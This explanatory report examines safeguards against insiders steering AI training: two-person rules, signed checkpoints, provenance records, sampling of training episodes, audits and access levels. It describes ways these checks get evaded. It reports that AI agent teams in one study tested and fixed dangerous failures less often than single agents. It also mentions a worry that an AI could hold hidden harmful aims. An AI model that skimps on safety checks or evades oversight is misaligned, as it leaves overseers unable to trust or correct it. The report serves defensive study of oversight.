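Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person authorise each model release and any change to a training dataset or the filters that clean it. A company could extend the rule to launching a training run and to changes in the code that scores the model in reinforcement learning.

| Step | What the second person approves | What they would need to see |
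|---|---|---|
| Data change | Adding, removing or altering training data | Where the data came from, who wants the change and why |
| Reward code | The code and instructions that score the model's attempts | Examples of behaviour that would now score higher or lower |
| Launch | The data, code and settings for the whole run | Everything that differs from the last approved run |
| Replacing a checkpoint | Which saved copy the next stage starts from | Proof that the previous stage produced it |
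| Release | The model that users will receive | Test results, and proof that this is the model tested |

A second person needs to do more than read a sample of the data before approving it. If 250 documents in a collection of ten million are bad, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one of them. The reviewer would do better to ask who added each batch and why. Post-training datasets are usually much smaller, so a reviewer can read a larger share of them, but Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet them less strictly than pretraining data.

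Reward code is short enough to read in full, but its effects are harder to foresee because a small difference in scoring can change the model's behaviour over many attempts. Reviewers also tend to miss faults they aren't looking for, which may be why Anthropic's checks missed the exposed chain of thought.

A launch combines hundreds of changes, too many for anyone to review again in an afternoon. The second person can still check that each change has an approval and ask about any that don't. This is mostly clerical, but it would catch a setting that somebody altered without approval on the last evening.

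Replacing a checkpoint is the easiest step to guard against. Banerjee and Aarne worry that someone could train a different model and substitute its weights for the real ones, so they recommend that companies sign each checkpoint. A computer uses the weights to calculate a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight, and an authorised person signs the code with a cryptographic key. The next team recalculates the code and compares it with the signed one. This check requires no judgement, but the person who produced the checkpoint should not be the only one who controls the key.

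A signature shows that a file hasn't changed since somebody signed it, but not whether the training was honest. It also cannot protect the weights during training, because they change constantly and there is no fixed code to compare them with. The Air Force puts physical seals on certain weapon components and has people other than the installers store the unused seals. But Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types of seal in which the testers defeated every one, in about five minutes on average, without leaving signs that the usual inspections would detect.

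Banerjee and Aarne want someone to verify independently, at release, that the model going to users matches the authorised checkpoint. They also want a log of who approved the model, what testing took place and how the model should behave. Anthropic has said since 2025 that access to its model weights requires authorisation from two people, which protects mainly against theft.

Another of Banerjee and Aarne's proposals would make review harder. They suggest that different teams build different stages of the data filters, so that no single insider understands the whole system. They concede that this lowers productivity and concentrates power in the few people who understand all of it. Those few would also be the only people qualified to approve a change that affected several stages.

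### Ten changes and one reviewer

How well a two-person rule works depends heavily on who does the reviewing, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reviewer checks 60% of changes properly and approves the rest without checking. When they do check a bad change, they spot the problem half the time. They therefore catch 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of bad changes, so a single bad change has a 70% chance of passing.

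An insider who needs ten changes approved is much less likely to succeed than one who needs a single change, provided that a different reviewer handles each change and the reviewers' lapses are independent. If each change has a 0.70 probability of passing, the probability that all ten pass is 0.70^10, or about 0.03.

Now suppose that one reviewer handles all ten changes, and that 60% of reviewers always look properly while the other 40% never do. If the insider's reviewer never looks, all ten changes pass. If the reviewer always looks, the probability that all ten pass is about 0.001. The overall probability that all ten pass is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.001, or about 0.40.

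| Bad changes needed | A fresh reviewer for each | One reviewer who always or never looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 55% |
| 5 | 17% | 42% |
| 10 | 3% | 40% |

Both arrangements would look the same in a company's statistics, since every change has a second signature and reviewers catch 30% of bad changes on average. But with a single reviewer, the insider's chance of success never falls below 40%, however many changes the plan requires. Real teams are probably closer to having a single reviewer than a fresh one for each change, because the same two or three colleagues tend to review each other's work.

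Rotating reviewers helps only with plans that take several steps. Someone who needs a single change still succeeds 70% of the time. Adding a second independent reviewer would reduce that to 49%, and getting the first reviewer to look properly every time would reduce it to 50%.

The company also has to keep track of what its reviewers reject. If an author can quietly take a rejected change to another colleague, the probability that one of the two approves it is 91%. Recording each rejection and showing it to the next reviewer would fix this with little effort.

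### Bribes, dice, medicines and code

Companies and governments often call the two-person rule the *four-eyes principle* and recommend it as a safeguard against corruption. Schickora (2011) tested it in a laboratory game in which players could exchange bribes at other people's expense. Pairs who had to agree on a decision chose the corrupt option more often than individuals deciding alone. Judging by the messages between partners, arguments about profit may have displaced concern for the people who would lose.

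Weisel and Shalvi (2015) found something similar with dice. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number, and a second player then did the same. If the numbers matched, both players received money, with more for higher numbers. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time, but these pairs reported a match 82% of the time. People who rolled and reported both numbers alone claimed a match about 55% of the time, so having a partner made dishonesty more common.

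In both experiments, the second person profited from the wrongdoing. When a lie in the dice game benefited only the other player, reported matches fell to roughly 42%, still well above the rate expected from honest reporting. A reviewer at an AI company would usually gain nothing from a colleague's private plan, so these results apply mainly to reviewers who share a bonus or deadline with the person whose work they review. The experiments also involved small stakes and no risk of prison.

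Evidence about honest second checkers comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012) reviewed 16 studies of the practice and found too little evidence to say whether it worked. In the one controlled trial, errors fell by 29%, from 2.98 per 1,000 medicines with one nurse checking to 2.12 with two.

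Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to children in an Australian hospital. The nurses nearly always did the second check when the rules required it, but they seldom did it independently. Usually the first nurse told the second what the answer should be, and the second agreed. Doses checked this way had no fewer errors than doses checked by one nurse alone. The researchers did not assign nurses to different methods, so other differences could have affected the comparison. The study still suggests that a code reviewer should read a change before reading the author's explanation of it.

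Software companies have long required colleagues to review code, though mostly to find honest mistakes. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied the practice at Microsoft, where people most often said they reviewed code to find defects, but only 14% of the 570 review comments they classified were about defects. More suggested ways to make the code tidier or easier to maintain.

Reviewers looking for security flaws also miss many. Edmundson and colleagues (2013) paid 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. The developers found between two and three on average, and none found all seven. More experienced developers did not necessarily do better. In an experiment with 150 developers, Braz and colleagues (2022) found that participants detected far more vulnerabilities when told to look for security problems, but adding a checklist made no clear difference.

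These developers were examining common flaws in ordinary software. An insider would choose a less familiar flaw and give a plausible reason for it, so reviewers would probably catch fewer than these figures imply. None of the studies measured how often a reviewer notices that a colleague is steering an AI model.

### Can more checkers make things worse?

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding them could reduce security. Engineers often duplicate an important part so that a machine keeps working if one copy fails, a practice called redundancy. Sagan argued that this reasoning can fail in three ways when the parts are people.

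Each new guard might be an insider who helps attackers defeat all the other guards. Similarly, an extra aircraft engine helps if another one stops, but it could also catch fire. Guards may relax because they expect others to do the work, as students in the intercom experiment left the emergency to each other. An organisation that feels safer may also take more risks. Bunn and Sagan later cited a database in which guards had committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

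Sagan illustrated the problem of relaxing guards with a simple model. One guard working alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. With six guards, nobody does anything useful. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had measured how strong the effect was, and that modest changes to the assumption reversed the result. He supposed instead that each new guard multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. If any one guard can stop the attack and they act independently, the models give these chances of stopping it:

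| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Adding a second guard helps in all three versions, including Sagan's own. It would do harm only if working with a partner reduced each guard's effectiveness from 75% to below 50%. Sagan's warning is therefore a weak objection to a two-person rule and a stronger one to a form that needs six signatures. A traitorous reviewer is also less dangerous than a traitorous guard, because a reviewer can refuse a change but cannot make one alone.

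Bunn added that some security measures require enough staff. A very small team may be unable to put two people on every critical task, and a three-person rule, which Russia's nuclear weapons guards use, requires even more people.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* includes other replies. George Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, because each guard may be unable to do the whole job. A reviewer who does not understand the code has the same limitation. Yellman thought Sagan had exaggerated the pitfalls, while Carroll thought redundancy's most important effect was the feeling of safety.

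Ghaffarzadegan also simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. Security improved at first as the organisation hired guards, then fell before reaching its target, because infiltrators became more common. Guards who relaxed made this worse. Overconfidence did not cause a decline by itself, but left the organisation more exposed to infiltrators. These results depend on the assumption that the organisation's ability to supervise guards stays the same as their number grows. A company that trained and monitored its new reviewers might avoid the decline.

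Bunn suggested running exercises in which mock attackers test the guards, instead of arguing from assumptions. He thought people outside the guard force should design the exercises, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they slack off. AI companies could test their reviewers in a similar way. Banerjee and Aarne propose planting known bad samples in training data to see whether the filters catch them. A security team could also submit harmless but improper changes and count how many the reviewers approve, which would replace the invented 30% with a measured figure.

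### AI agents as the second reviewer

An AI agent is a cheap second reviewer that does not get bored, so it can examine the tenth change as closely as the first. If it reviewed every change properly and caught bad ones half the time, the probability that ten bad changes would all pass would be about 0.001.

That figure assumes that misses are independent of each other. But a reviewing agent that shares a blind spot with the model that wrote the code is like the reviewer who never looks, at least for changes that fall in that blind spot.

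*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether review makes groups of agents safer. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible with the data provided, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, using five Claude models and running each arrangement about 30 times.

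The share of the sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams built with Anthropic's Mythos Preview than for the same model alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17.

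Srinivasan and colleagues then required a reviewer to approve each coder's work before it counted as finished. They tried review by dedicated reviewers, by fellow coders and by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap.

In the transcripts, agents in teams tested the complete program less often than an agent working alone, so they discovered fewer of its dangerous failures. They were also less likely to fix the ones they discovered. These three differences may help explain the gap, and statistically accounted for 84% of it in the sepsis task but much less in the news task. Like the five teams with one sign each, a reviewer who approves one piece of the program may have no reason to object, even when the pieces together are unsafe.

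Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. This agent was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it. The most reliable approach was to have a safety lead and also give every agent a written safety specification. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent, though one model's teams only partly recovered in the news task.

None of these agents was working against the others, and the scores measured how well a team balanced safety against cost, so the experiment did not test whether reviewers catch a hostile change. All the models also came from one company. But the results suggest that an AI company should not rely on approvals of individual changes, and should make someone responsible for the combined effect of those changes. To protect against insiders, that person should be able to stop a run but not alter it, because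 a safety lead who could change any file, as in the experiment, could do more damage than any other insider.

For critical steps, an AI agent's approval should probably supplement the second person's approval, not replace it. The person who made a change may have written the reviewing agent's instructions, or may be able to rerun the agent until it approves. The agent would be harder to manipulate if someone else configured it and every verdict were recorded.

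### Cost, collusion and rank

Two-person rules take a lot of staff time if they cover every change. Suppose an organisation makes 200 changes a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 67 hours, or a full day's work for eight people. Reviewers would soon approve most changes unread. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of their recommended measures slow work enough to discourage companies from adopting them. A company would probably benefit more from carefully reviewing the few steps that determine how the model turns out than from requiring a second signature on every change.

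The delay from waiting for a second person is hardest to accept when something breaks. If a run fails at three in the morning, thousands of costly chips may sit idle until that person wakes up. The Air Force lets staff break its two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people or a weapon's security, but it specifically excludes war exercises. An AI company would need a similarly narrow exception, with a review the next day, because a launch deadline can feel like an emergency.

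Two people can also collude, as happened in nearly half of ACFE's fraud cases. The second person can also be forced to take part. The Northern Bank's vault opened only if two managers worked together, so the robbers coerced two of them.

Collusion is easier when insiders can choose their own reviewers. Suppose that one colleague in 100 would knowingly approve a bad change for a friend, and that the insider knows who would. An insider who can choose among 50 eligible reviewers has a 39% chance of having at least one who would agree, compared with 1% if the company picks the reviewer at random. Many engineering teams let authors choose their own reviewers, usually because the author knows who understands the code.

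A reviewer who works for the author of a change is a more ordinary problem, because it requires no conspiracy. The Thiokol engineer who proposed closing the O-ring problems did so because someone had asked him to. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier calculation still spots 30% of bad changes but objects to only half of those when the author is their boss. The probability that ten bad changes all pass, each with a fresh reviewer, would then rise from 3% to about 20%. An executive can go further and order one subordinate to make a change and another to approve it, in which case the company's records would show two signatures for one person's decision.

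Banning managers from using their own staff as reviewers would remove the most obvious pressure on reviewers to approve changes. But the people who understand a research lead's work best are usually on the lead's team, and a reviewer from elsewhere in the company may not know enough to recognize a change they should refuse, even if they are free to refuse it.

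## What can cross-team review and shared records add, and at what cost to secrecy?

Someone who signs off a change to a training run usually sees only that change. In the invented example of a model that favours one company's products, six teams each saw a trace of the misuse and had an innocent explanation for it. Requiring a second signature on every step would have added more people who each judged a single file or setting. None of them would have known that one person had asked for four of the changes, or that the plan for the run didn't mention those four. To notice that, someone has to look at all the changes together, using a record of them.

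### From the record to the report

Banerjee and Aarne describe a very detailed provenance record. At each training step, the company would store the weights before and after, the batch of data, the settings, the model's error and the random numbers used. It would also log every filter that staff applied to the data, the web address and date of each document, and which model wrote any model-generated text. They expect that storing all of this for every step would be impractical without further research. An auditor also could not simply rerun the training and compare the results, because the same data and settings do not reliably produce identical weights, so a small difference might mean nothing.

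A company could keep a shorter record of the data, code, settings and approvals, with enough checkpoints to compare one stage with the next. Anthropic has set a goal of keeping central records of its development work. The software that runs the jobs should write the entries, because people forget details or leave them out on purpose. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend storage that prevents anyone from overwriting old entries. Kerviel's fraud was discovered because the accountants at Société Générale had a copy of his trades that he could not alter.

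Suppose a company reviews a run in this way before release. The reviewer works on a different model or in an audit department, so the project's lead has no say over their pay or next job. They compare the approved plan, which lists 40 datasets, with the record of what ran, which lists 41. Someone added the extra dataset nine days into the run, and its approval is dated the next morning. The reviewer finds out who requested it, looks up that person's other requests from the same weeks, and checks their explanation against the logs. GM's investigators did not manage to make that last check with the engineer who had changed the ignition switch.

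If the explanation doesn't hold up, the reviewer can halt the release but cannot alter the model. Their report goes to someone the project's lead cannot dismiss, such as a committee of the board. Thiokol's engineers had the facts about the O-rings, but they had no power to halt the launch and no one independent to report to. A halt costs money, so a company might let it lapse after two days unless the committee extends it. This would also limit the damage a careless or malicious reviewer could do.

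Somebody also has to read the record. Kerviel's manager had access to a database of every trade his desk made each day, and inspectors at Société Générale concluded that consulting it regularly would have exposed the fraud. The manager instead checked the desk's net position, and did so properly, but Kerviel's invented trades had made that figure look normal.

Comparing the plan with the run finds only what people did outside the plan. A research lead who listed the unwanted data in the plan under an unremarkable name would pass this check, so the reviewer also has to read some of the files and decide how many.

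### Audits, holidays and new jobs

Banks have long tried to catch dishonest staff by having someone else see their work. Internal auditors check other departments, and some banks also move people between jobs or make them take leave. The frauds that ACFE collected allow a rough comparison between organisations with and without these controls.

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
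|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Automated monitoring of data | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Job rotation or compulsory leave | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Internal audit department | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 18 months |
| Employee support programmes | $80,000 | $125,000 | 12 months | 12 months |

In the last row, organisations that offered support programmes, such as counselling, lost 36% less per fraud, a slightly bigger difference than for an internal audit department. Support programmes have no obvious way of catching a thief, so part of each difference in losses must come from something other than the control itself, such as better management. The durations are more convincing, because support programmes made no difference to them. Surprise audits were associated with the largest difference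 in duration of any control that ACFE studied, which makes sense, since an insider can prepare for a review whose date they know.

Compulsory leave depends on the idea that most frauds need constant attention. The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) asks banks to keep people in sensitive jobs away from their work for at least two consecutive weeks. Pending transactions then have time to clear, and a colleague has to process the absent person's daily work. The bank must also cut off the person's remote access and stop colleagues from carrying out that person's instructions. Managers must document any exception they grant and tell the internal auditors.

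John Rusnak, a currency trader at the American bank Allfirst, lost $691 million over five years before the bank discovered the losses in 2002. Bushe reported in the *Irish Echo* on an investigation by Eugene Ludwig, a former US bank regulator. It found that Rusnak took holidays, but the bank let him keep trading remotely from his computer, so nobody had to take over his work. Ludwig also found that Rusnak had bullied people who questioned him, and that many of the staff who should have checked him were inexperienced and poorly trained. The bank dismissed its head of internal audit and five other managers.

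If an AI company made leave compulsory, a research lead could still have agents keep working from instructions written the week before. For the absence to reveal anything, a colleague would have to take over the agents as well as the lead's other work, and read what the lead had told them to do.

*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) measures a second effect of moving people between jobs at a large bank in Argentina. The bank's loan officers managed loans to companies and rated how likely each company was to repay, so a poor rating reflected on the officer's own work. The bank normally gave each company a new officer after three years. The researchers compared the officers' ratings with other banks' ratings of the same companies.

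Over the first two years, officers' ratings became more optimistic and less useful. After allowing for other banks' ratings, the researchers found that by the end of the second year, companies rated 2 on a five-point scale were no more likely to default than companies rated 1. Towards the end of the third year, when a new officer was about to see the file, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default. Ratings became more useful even where the handover never happened, so expecting a successor was enough to improve them.

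The officers had good reason to report bad news early. Those who downgraded a company in the third year later managed about 15% fewer companies, but the harm to their careers was two to four times as great if a successor exposed the bad news. Rotation had no effect on the oldest quarter of officers, perhaps because their reputations were already settled, so it may also have little effect on senior researchers at an AI company.

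Rotation can also backfire. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied an Indian bank that lent to farmers who kept no accounts. The loans ran for a year, and officers moved to another branch after about three years. Loans made in the last six months of a posting were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones, and those made in the last month were 22% more likely. Bhowal and colleagues concluded that officers put less effort into loans that would outlast their posting, because the bank could not tell whether they or their successor had caused a default. But the bank did have records of farmers' past defaults, and officers lent to farmers with a default on file less often at the end of a posting than at the start.

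Together, the two studies suggest that a successor keeps people honest only if the predecessor leaves records that the successor can check. An engineer who takes over part of a training run that has no provenance record could not tell a colleague's mistake from a machine fault, let alone from misuse. Rotating staff every three years is too slow to catch something that happens within a run of a few months, although two weeks of leave would fit into one. Each rotation also gives one more person detailed knowledge of a sensitive system.

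### How many episodes to read

A reviewer cannot read every episode of reinforcement learning (each attempt by the model at a task), but a random sample may be enough to reveal a fault. If a share *p* of episodes is faulty and the reviewer reads *n* of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one faulty episode is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Anthropic's larger accidental error, which exposed the chain of thought to the scoring code, affected about 8% of episodes. The chance that a sample of 100 would include none of these is 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. Its smaller error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so a sample of the same size would have had at most about a 1% chance of including one.

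| Share of faulty episodes | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

Redwood Research also thinks that 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error, but only if someone had clearly told the inspector that the scoring code must not see the chain of thought. The sample would have contained about eight faulty episodes, and an inspector without that instruction could have read all eight and seen nothing wrong.

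Deliberate misuse is harder to review for than a breach of a precise rule. A reviewer can test an episode against the rule "The scoring code must not see the chain of thought," but "Nobody should be steering the model" is too imprecise to test in this way. The reviewer needs narrower questions, such as whether the scoring code treats one company's products differently from another's, and will miss whatever nobody thought to ask about.

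Rare faults are easier to find if the reviewer can guess where they are. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's smaller error fell mostly near the end of training, when it may have had more influence on the finished model, and suggests that auditors pay special attention to such stages. If 0.01% of all episodes are faulty and all of them fall in the last 1% of the run, then 1% of the episodes in that part are faulty. A random sample of 100 episodes from that part has a 63% chance of including a faulty one, compared with 1% for a sample of the same size from the whole run.

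Software can check far more episodes than a person can read. Redwood Research suggests altering only the chain of thought in a random set of episodes and seeing whether the score changes. If it changes by more than the usual random variation, the scoring code must be using the chain of thought. A company could similarly look for some kinds of steering by swapping the names of two firms in an episode and scoring it again. Redwood Research estimates that setting up a process to catch the accidental errors fairly reliably before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks, which is very little for a company of Anthropic's size.

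### The case for tight access

Every control described so far requires more people to see more of the work. Any of them might steal it, for example because they work for a foreign government or give in to a bribe or a threat, and dismissing them afterward would not make it secret again.

Secrecy can protect a model from tampering as well as theft. Banerjee and Aarne note that an outsider who knows how a company filters its training data can prepare harmful data that the filters will miss. This is one reason they propose splitting the filters among several teams.

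They concede that the split would leave unusual power with the few people who understood the whole system. If one of those people weakened a filter, each team could confirm only that its own part still worked. Compartments in the intelligence services likewise limited both what a spy could steal and what colleagues could notice.

### The case against secret projects

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that companies will keep their most important systems too secret. By AGI he means an AI system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He expects the first company to build one to hide it for months from the public and from most of its own staff. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and government officials would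 decide which warnings to take seriously. They would bring in few outside experts because each one might leak.

Kokotajlo mainly worries that such a small group would fail to notice that the AI had harmful aims of its own. But he also thinks that even well-meaning leaders would feel tempted to misuse the system, with hardly anyone in a position to object. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. That secrecy shut out legislators who might have stopped the project, but failed to prevent the spying it was meant to guard against.

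He used to believe that openness would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they are racing about as hard as they can anyway, and that China will learn what American companies are doing whether or not the American public does. As a compromise, he proposes that companies publish what their best systems can do and why they consider them safe, and let thousands of outside researchers test the systems under close monitoring, without releasing the weights. He admits that hostile groups would learn some things sooner, and says he is not confident in the argument.

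The claim about China is more convincing for some secrets than for others. A foreign intelligence service may well find out that a project exists and roughly how capable its models are, but that doesn't mean it already has the weights or the detailed training methods. Kokotajlo would keep the weights secret too. His argument therefore supports telling many people what a company is doing much more than it supports letting many people copy the files.

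Security can also be a pretext. Forethought warns that executives or officials could demand exclusive access to the most capable systems on security grounds. An honest security officer and a dishonest executive might ask for the same restriction and give the same respectable reason. Offering them a reviewer who can look at the work but not copy it would help tell them apart, because the security officer has less reason to refuse.

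### Ten readers or two hundred

Wider access makes both leaks and the detection of misuse more likely. To illustrate when this trade-off is worthwhile with invented numbers, suppose each person who can read a project's files has a 0.1% chance of leaking them and, if there is misuse, a 2% chance of noticing it, and that all these chances are independent.

| Readers | Chance of a leak | Chance that someone notices misuse, if there is any |
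|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 18% |
| 50 | 5% | 64% |
| 200 | 18% | 98% |

Going from ten readers to 50 raises the chance of detecting misuse by 45 percentage points and the chance of a leak by four. These figures aren't directly comparable, because any project can leak, while detection helps only on a project where somebody is misusing their access. If that happens on one project in 100, the extra readers reduce the chance of undetected misuse from about 0.8% to 0.4%, while raising the chance of a leak from 1% to 5%. They are worth adding only if undetected misuse would be at least roughly nine times as harmful as a leak. For an increase from 50 to 200 readers, it would have to be at least 38 times as harmful.

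So the decision depends heavily on which kind of misuse the company fears. If it fears a slight slant towards somebody's products, ten readers are probably enough, since a rival with a stolen copy of the model would be worse. If it fears a secret loyalty that could help one person seize power, as Forethought does, the misuse seems likely to be more than nine times as harmful as a leak, which would justify more readers. But nobody knows how often misuse occurs, and if it occurs on only one project in 1,000, it would have to be 86 times as harmful as a leak to justify them.

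The calculation leaves out deterrence, which is a reason to widen access, because an insider who expects 50 people to read the logs may not attempt misuse. It also leaves out diffusion of responsibility, where each reader assumes that somebody else is checking. If this cut each reader's chance of noticing misuse from 2% to 0.5%, 200 readers would together notice it 63% of the time, about as often as 50 readers at 2%, but with nearly four times the risk of a leak.

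### Seeing the changes without holding the weights

A company can give staff different levels of access. Most of what a colleague needs to notice something odd is in the list of changes, which shows who requested each one, who approved it and why. The weights don't help with this, because nobody can infer a motive from billions of numbers. A company could therefore show the list to hundreds of staff and let only a handful copy the weights.

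The list would still contain trade secrets, such as which data the company uses and how it sets up a run. But if leaking the list did a tenth as much harm as leaking everything, and undetected misuse were about as harmful as a full leak, it would be worth increasing the number of readers from 10 to 50. This assumes that people would notice as much from the list as from the files, though they would probably notice somewhat less. If an entry is too sensitive to show, the company could hide its contents but leave the date and names, so colleagues would know that a change existed and whom to ask about it. Forethought also recommends sharing information about how a company uses its computing power, which might reveal a large job that isn't part of any plan.

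A few specially vetted reviewers could see everything. Suppose five people each have the time and training to notice misuse 30% of the time, and each leaks as rarely as anyone else. Together they would notice it 83% of the time, with a 0.5% chance of a leak, which is better than 50 casual readers on both counts. This assumes the five are independent of each other and of the people whose work they check. If the project's lead chose them, or if they all had the same training and blind spot, 83% would be far too high. They would also become another small group with unusual power, so somebody would have to rotate them and read the log of what they looked at.

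Software could check the logs without showing them to anyone and report only the discrepancies. A simple program could do much of this, such as finding a dataset that appears in the record but not in the plan, or an approval dated after the change it approves. An AI model could handle vaguer questions, such as whether one person's changes over three months all push in the same direction. In ACFE's cases, automated data monitoring was associated with some of the largest differences in both loss and duration. But a program that wrongly flagged 1% of changes would produce 100 false alarms on a run with 10,000 changes, and people would have to investigate each one without starting to ignore them.

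People outside the company can sometimes take on this role. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent auditors with access to training processes, records of computing use and staff interviews. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI model could summarise anything too sensitive even for that, though a summary may leave out a detail that matters, as the summaries given to NASA's top reviewers did. Automated checks would continue between visits, because a finding about an AI system can go out of date within days.

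The full report would go to the company's board as well as its executives, and outsiders would get a shorter version. Brundage and colleagues also want rules to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before anyone moves between a company and its auditor. They compare the arrangement to the access companies already give financial auditors or possible buyers.

Outside auditors are the most promising check on a chief executive, because a chief executive can reassign every internal reviewer. For now, auditors would still have to trust much of what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible and recommend that leading companies aim for the second-lowest in the near term.

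## What have AI labs promised, and what do laws require?

Auditors can judge a company only against specific promises or legal duties. Since 2024, AI companies have published several promises about insiders. Most are meant to prevent the theft of model weights. Fewer are meant to prevent someone from altering a model during training, and the most ambitious of those is still a plan.

### Anthropic

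In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to the model's weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation, which soon expires. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that a thief would need a long time to copy such large files.

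The ASL-3 security standard is meant to prevent theft, but some of its measures also make tampering harder. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to the code repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure, and engineers must sign their changes cryptographically. But someone trying to steer a model would more likely change the training data or the code that scores the model's attempts.

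Anthropic does not claim that the standard would stop the insiders with the most access. On 14 May 2025, it amended a footnote in its safety policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders" and anyone working for a foreign state (Anthropic, 2026). The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It defines sophistication by access rather than skill, so an engineer who can request an hour's access to systems that process the weights is a sophisticated insider. An engineer who cannot, however skilled, is a "basic" insider, whom the standard covers.

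The exclusion limits what Anthropic promises but leaves all controls in place, including the two-person rule, which still applies to everyone who requests the weights. In February 2026, the company wrote that stopping sophisticated insiders would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved", as Delaney and colleagues note.

One critic argued that the footnote could exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, including staff at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models, when most readers would have guessed 50 to 100. Another pointed out that criminals often break in through an employee's account, so a promise to stop them is weaker if it excludes many technical employees. An Anthropic employee replied that far fewer people at the cloud companies had authorised access. The employee added that the main danger from models of that ability came from individuals and small terrorist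 groups, whom good general security would mostly keep out. The reply is reasonable about theft, but it does not address steering, because the excluded group probably includes the people best placed to steer a model.

Anthropic's most relevant promise is to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027. In its public safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it will keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. It plans to do this partly to make sure that nobody has manipulated a model's training. Such a system could bring together the six traces in the opening example. The goal was still open on 19 October 2026 and does not appear in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals the company has completed or substantially changed.

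Anthropic has already dropped another routine check that might have caught tampering. It had promised to examine a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for serious conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave. Anthropic stopped because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A later repeat also found nothing.

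Stopping saves effort if the existing reviews are good, but finding no problems could also mean that the check was too weak. The check covered conflicts that Claude itself could detect, and Claude might not detect a subtle slant. A rare fault might also not have appeared in a small sample.

Anthropic has made more progress on detecting changes made after training. It has built a prototype that checks whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights, and it now signs all the text that passes between its internal systems and its models. The signing has caught one harmless glitch. Like signed checkpoints, these measures could reveal that someone had secretly replaced a model, but not that someone had steered its training.

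Anthropic listed some other ideas but did not take them further. In October 2024, it described non-binding plans for several clearance levels, compartments for training techniques and a programme to encourage staff to report risks. In February 2026, it considered a trial of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles but chose two other projects instead.

Every full-time employee can read the roadmap without the redactions in the public version. Colleagues can therefore notice when a promised control is missing, but a malicious insider can also learn which controls are not ready yet.

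### OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), the company had a similar rule for weights. More than one person had to approve access to the storage that held them, and that access expired. OpenAI also required more than one approval before engineers could merge code into the live version of its research infrastructure, which protects against tampering with the systems that run the training. OpenAI said it sometimes had to allow exceptions, with other safeguards instead, because research requires quick changes.

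OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it screens and trains staff, monitors its systems for unusual activity and runs models in closed environments with restricted outside connections. It assesses four kinds of severe risk: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control. An insider who steered a model might contribute to any of these, but none is specifically about insiders.

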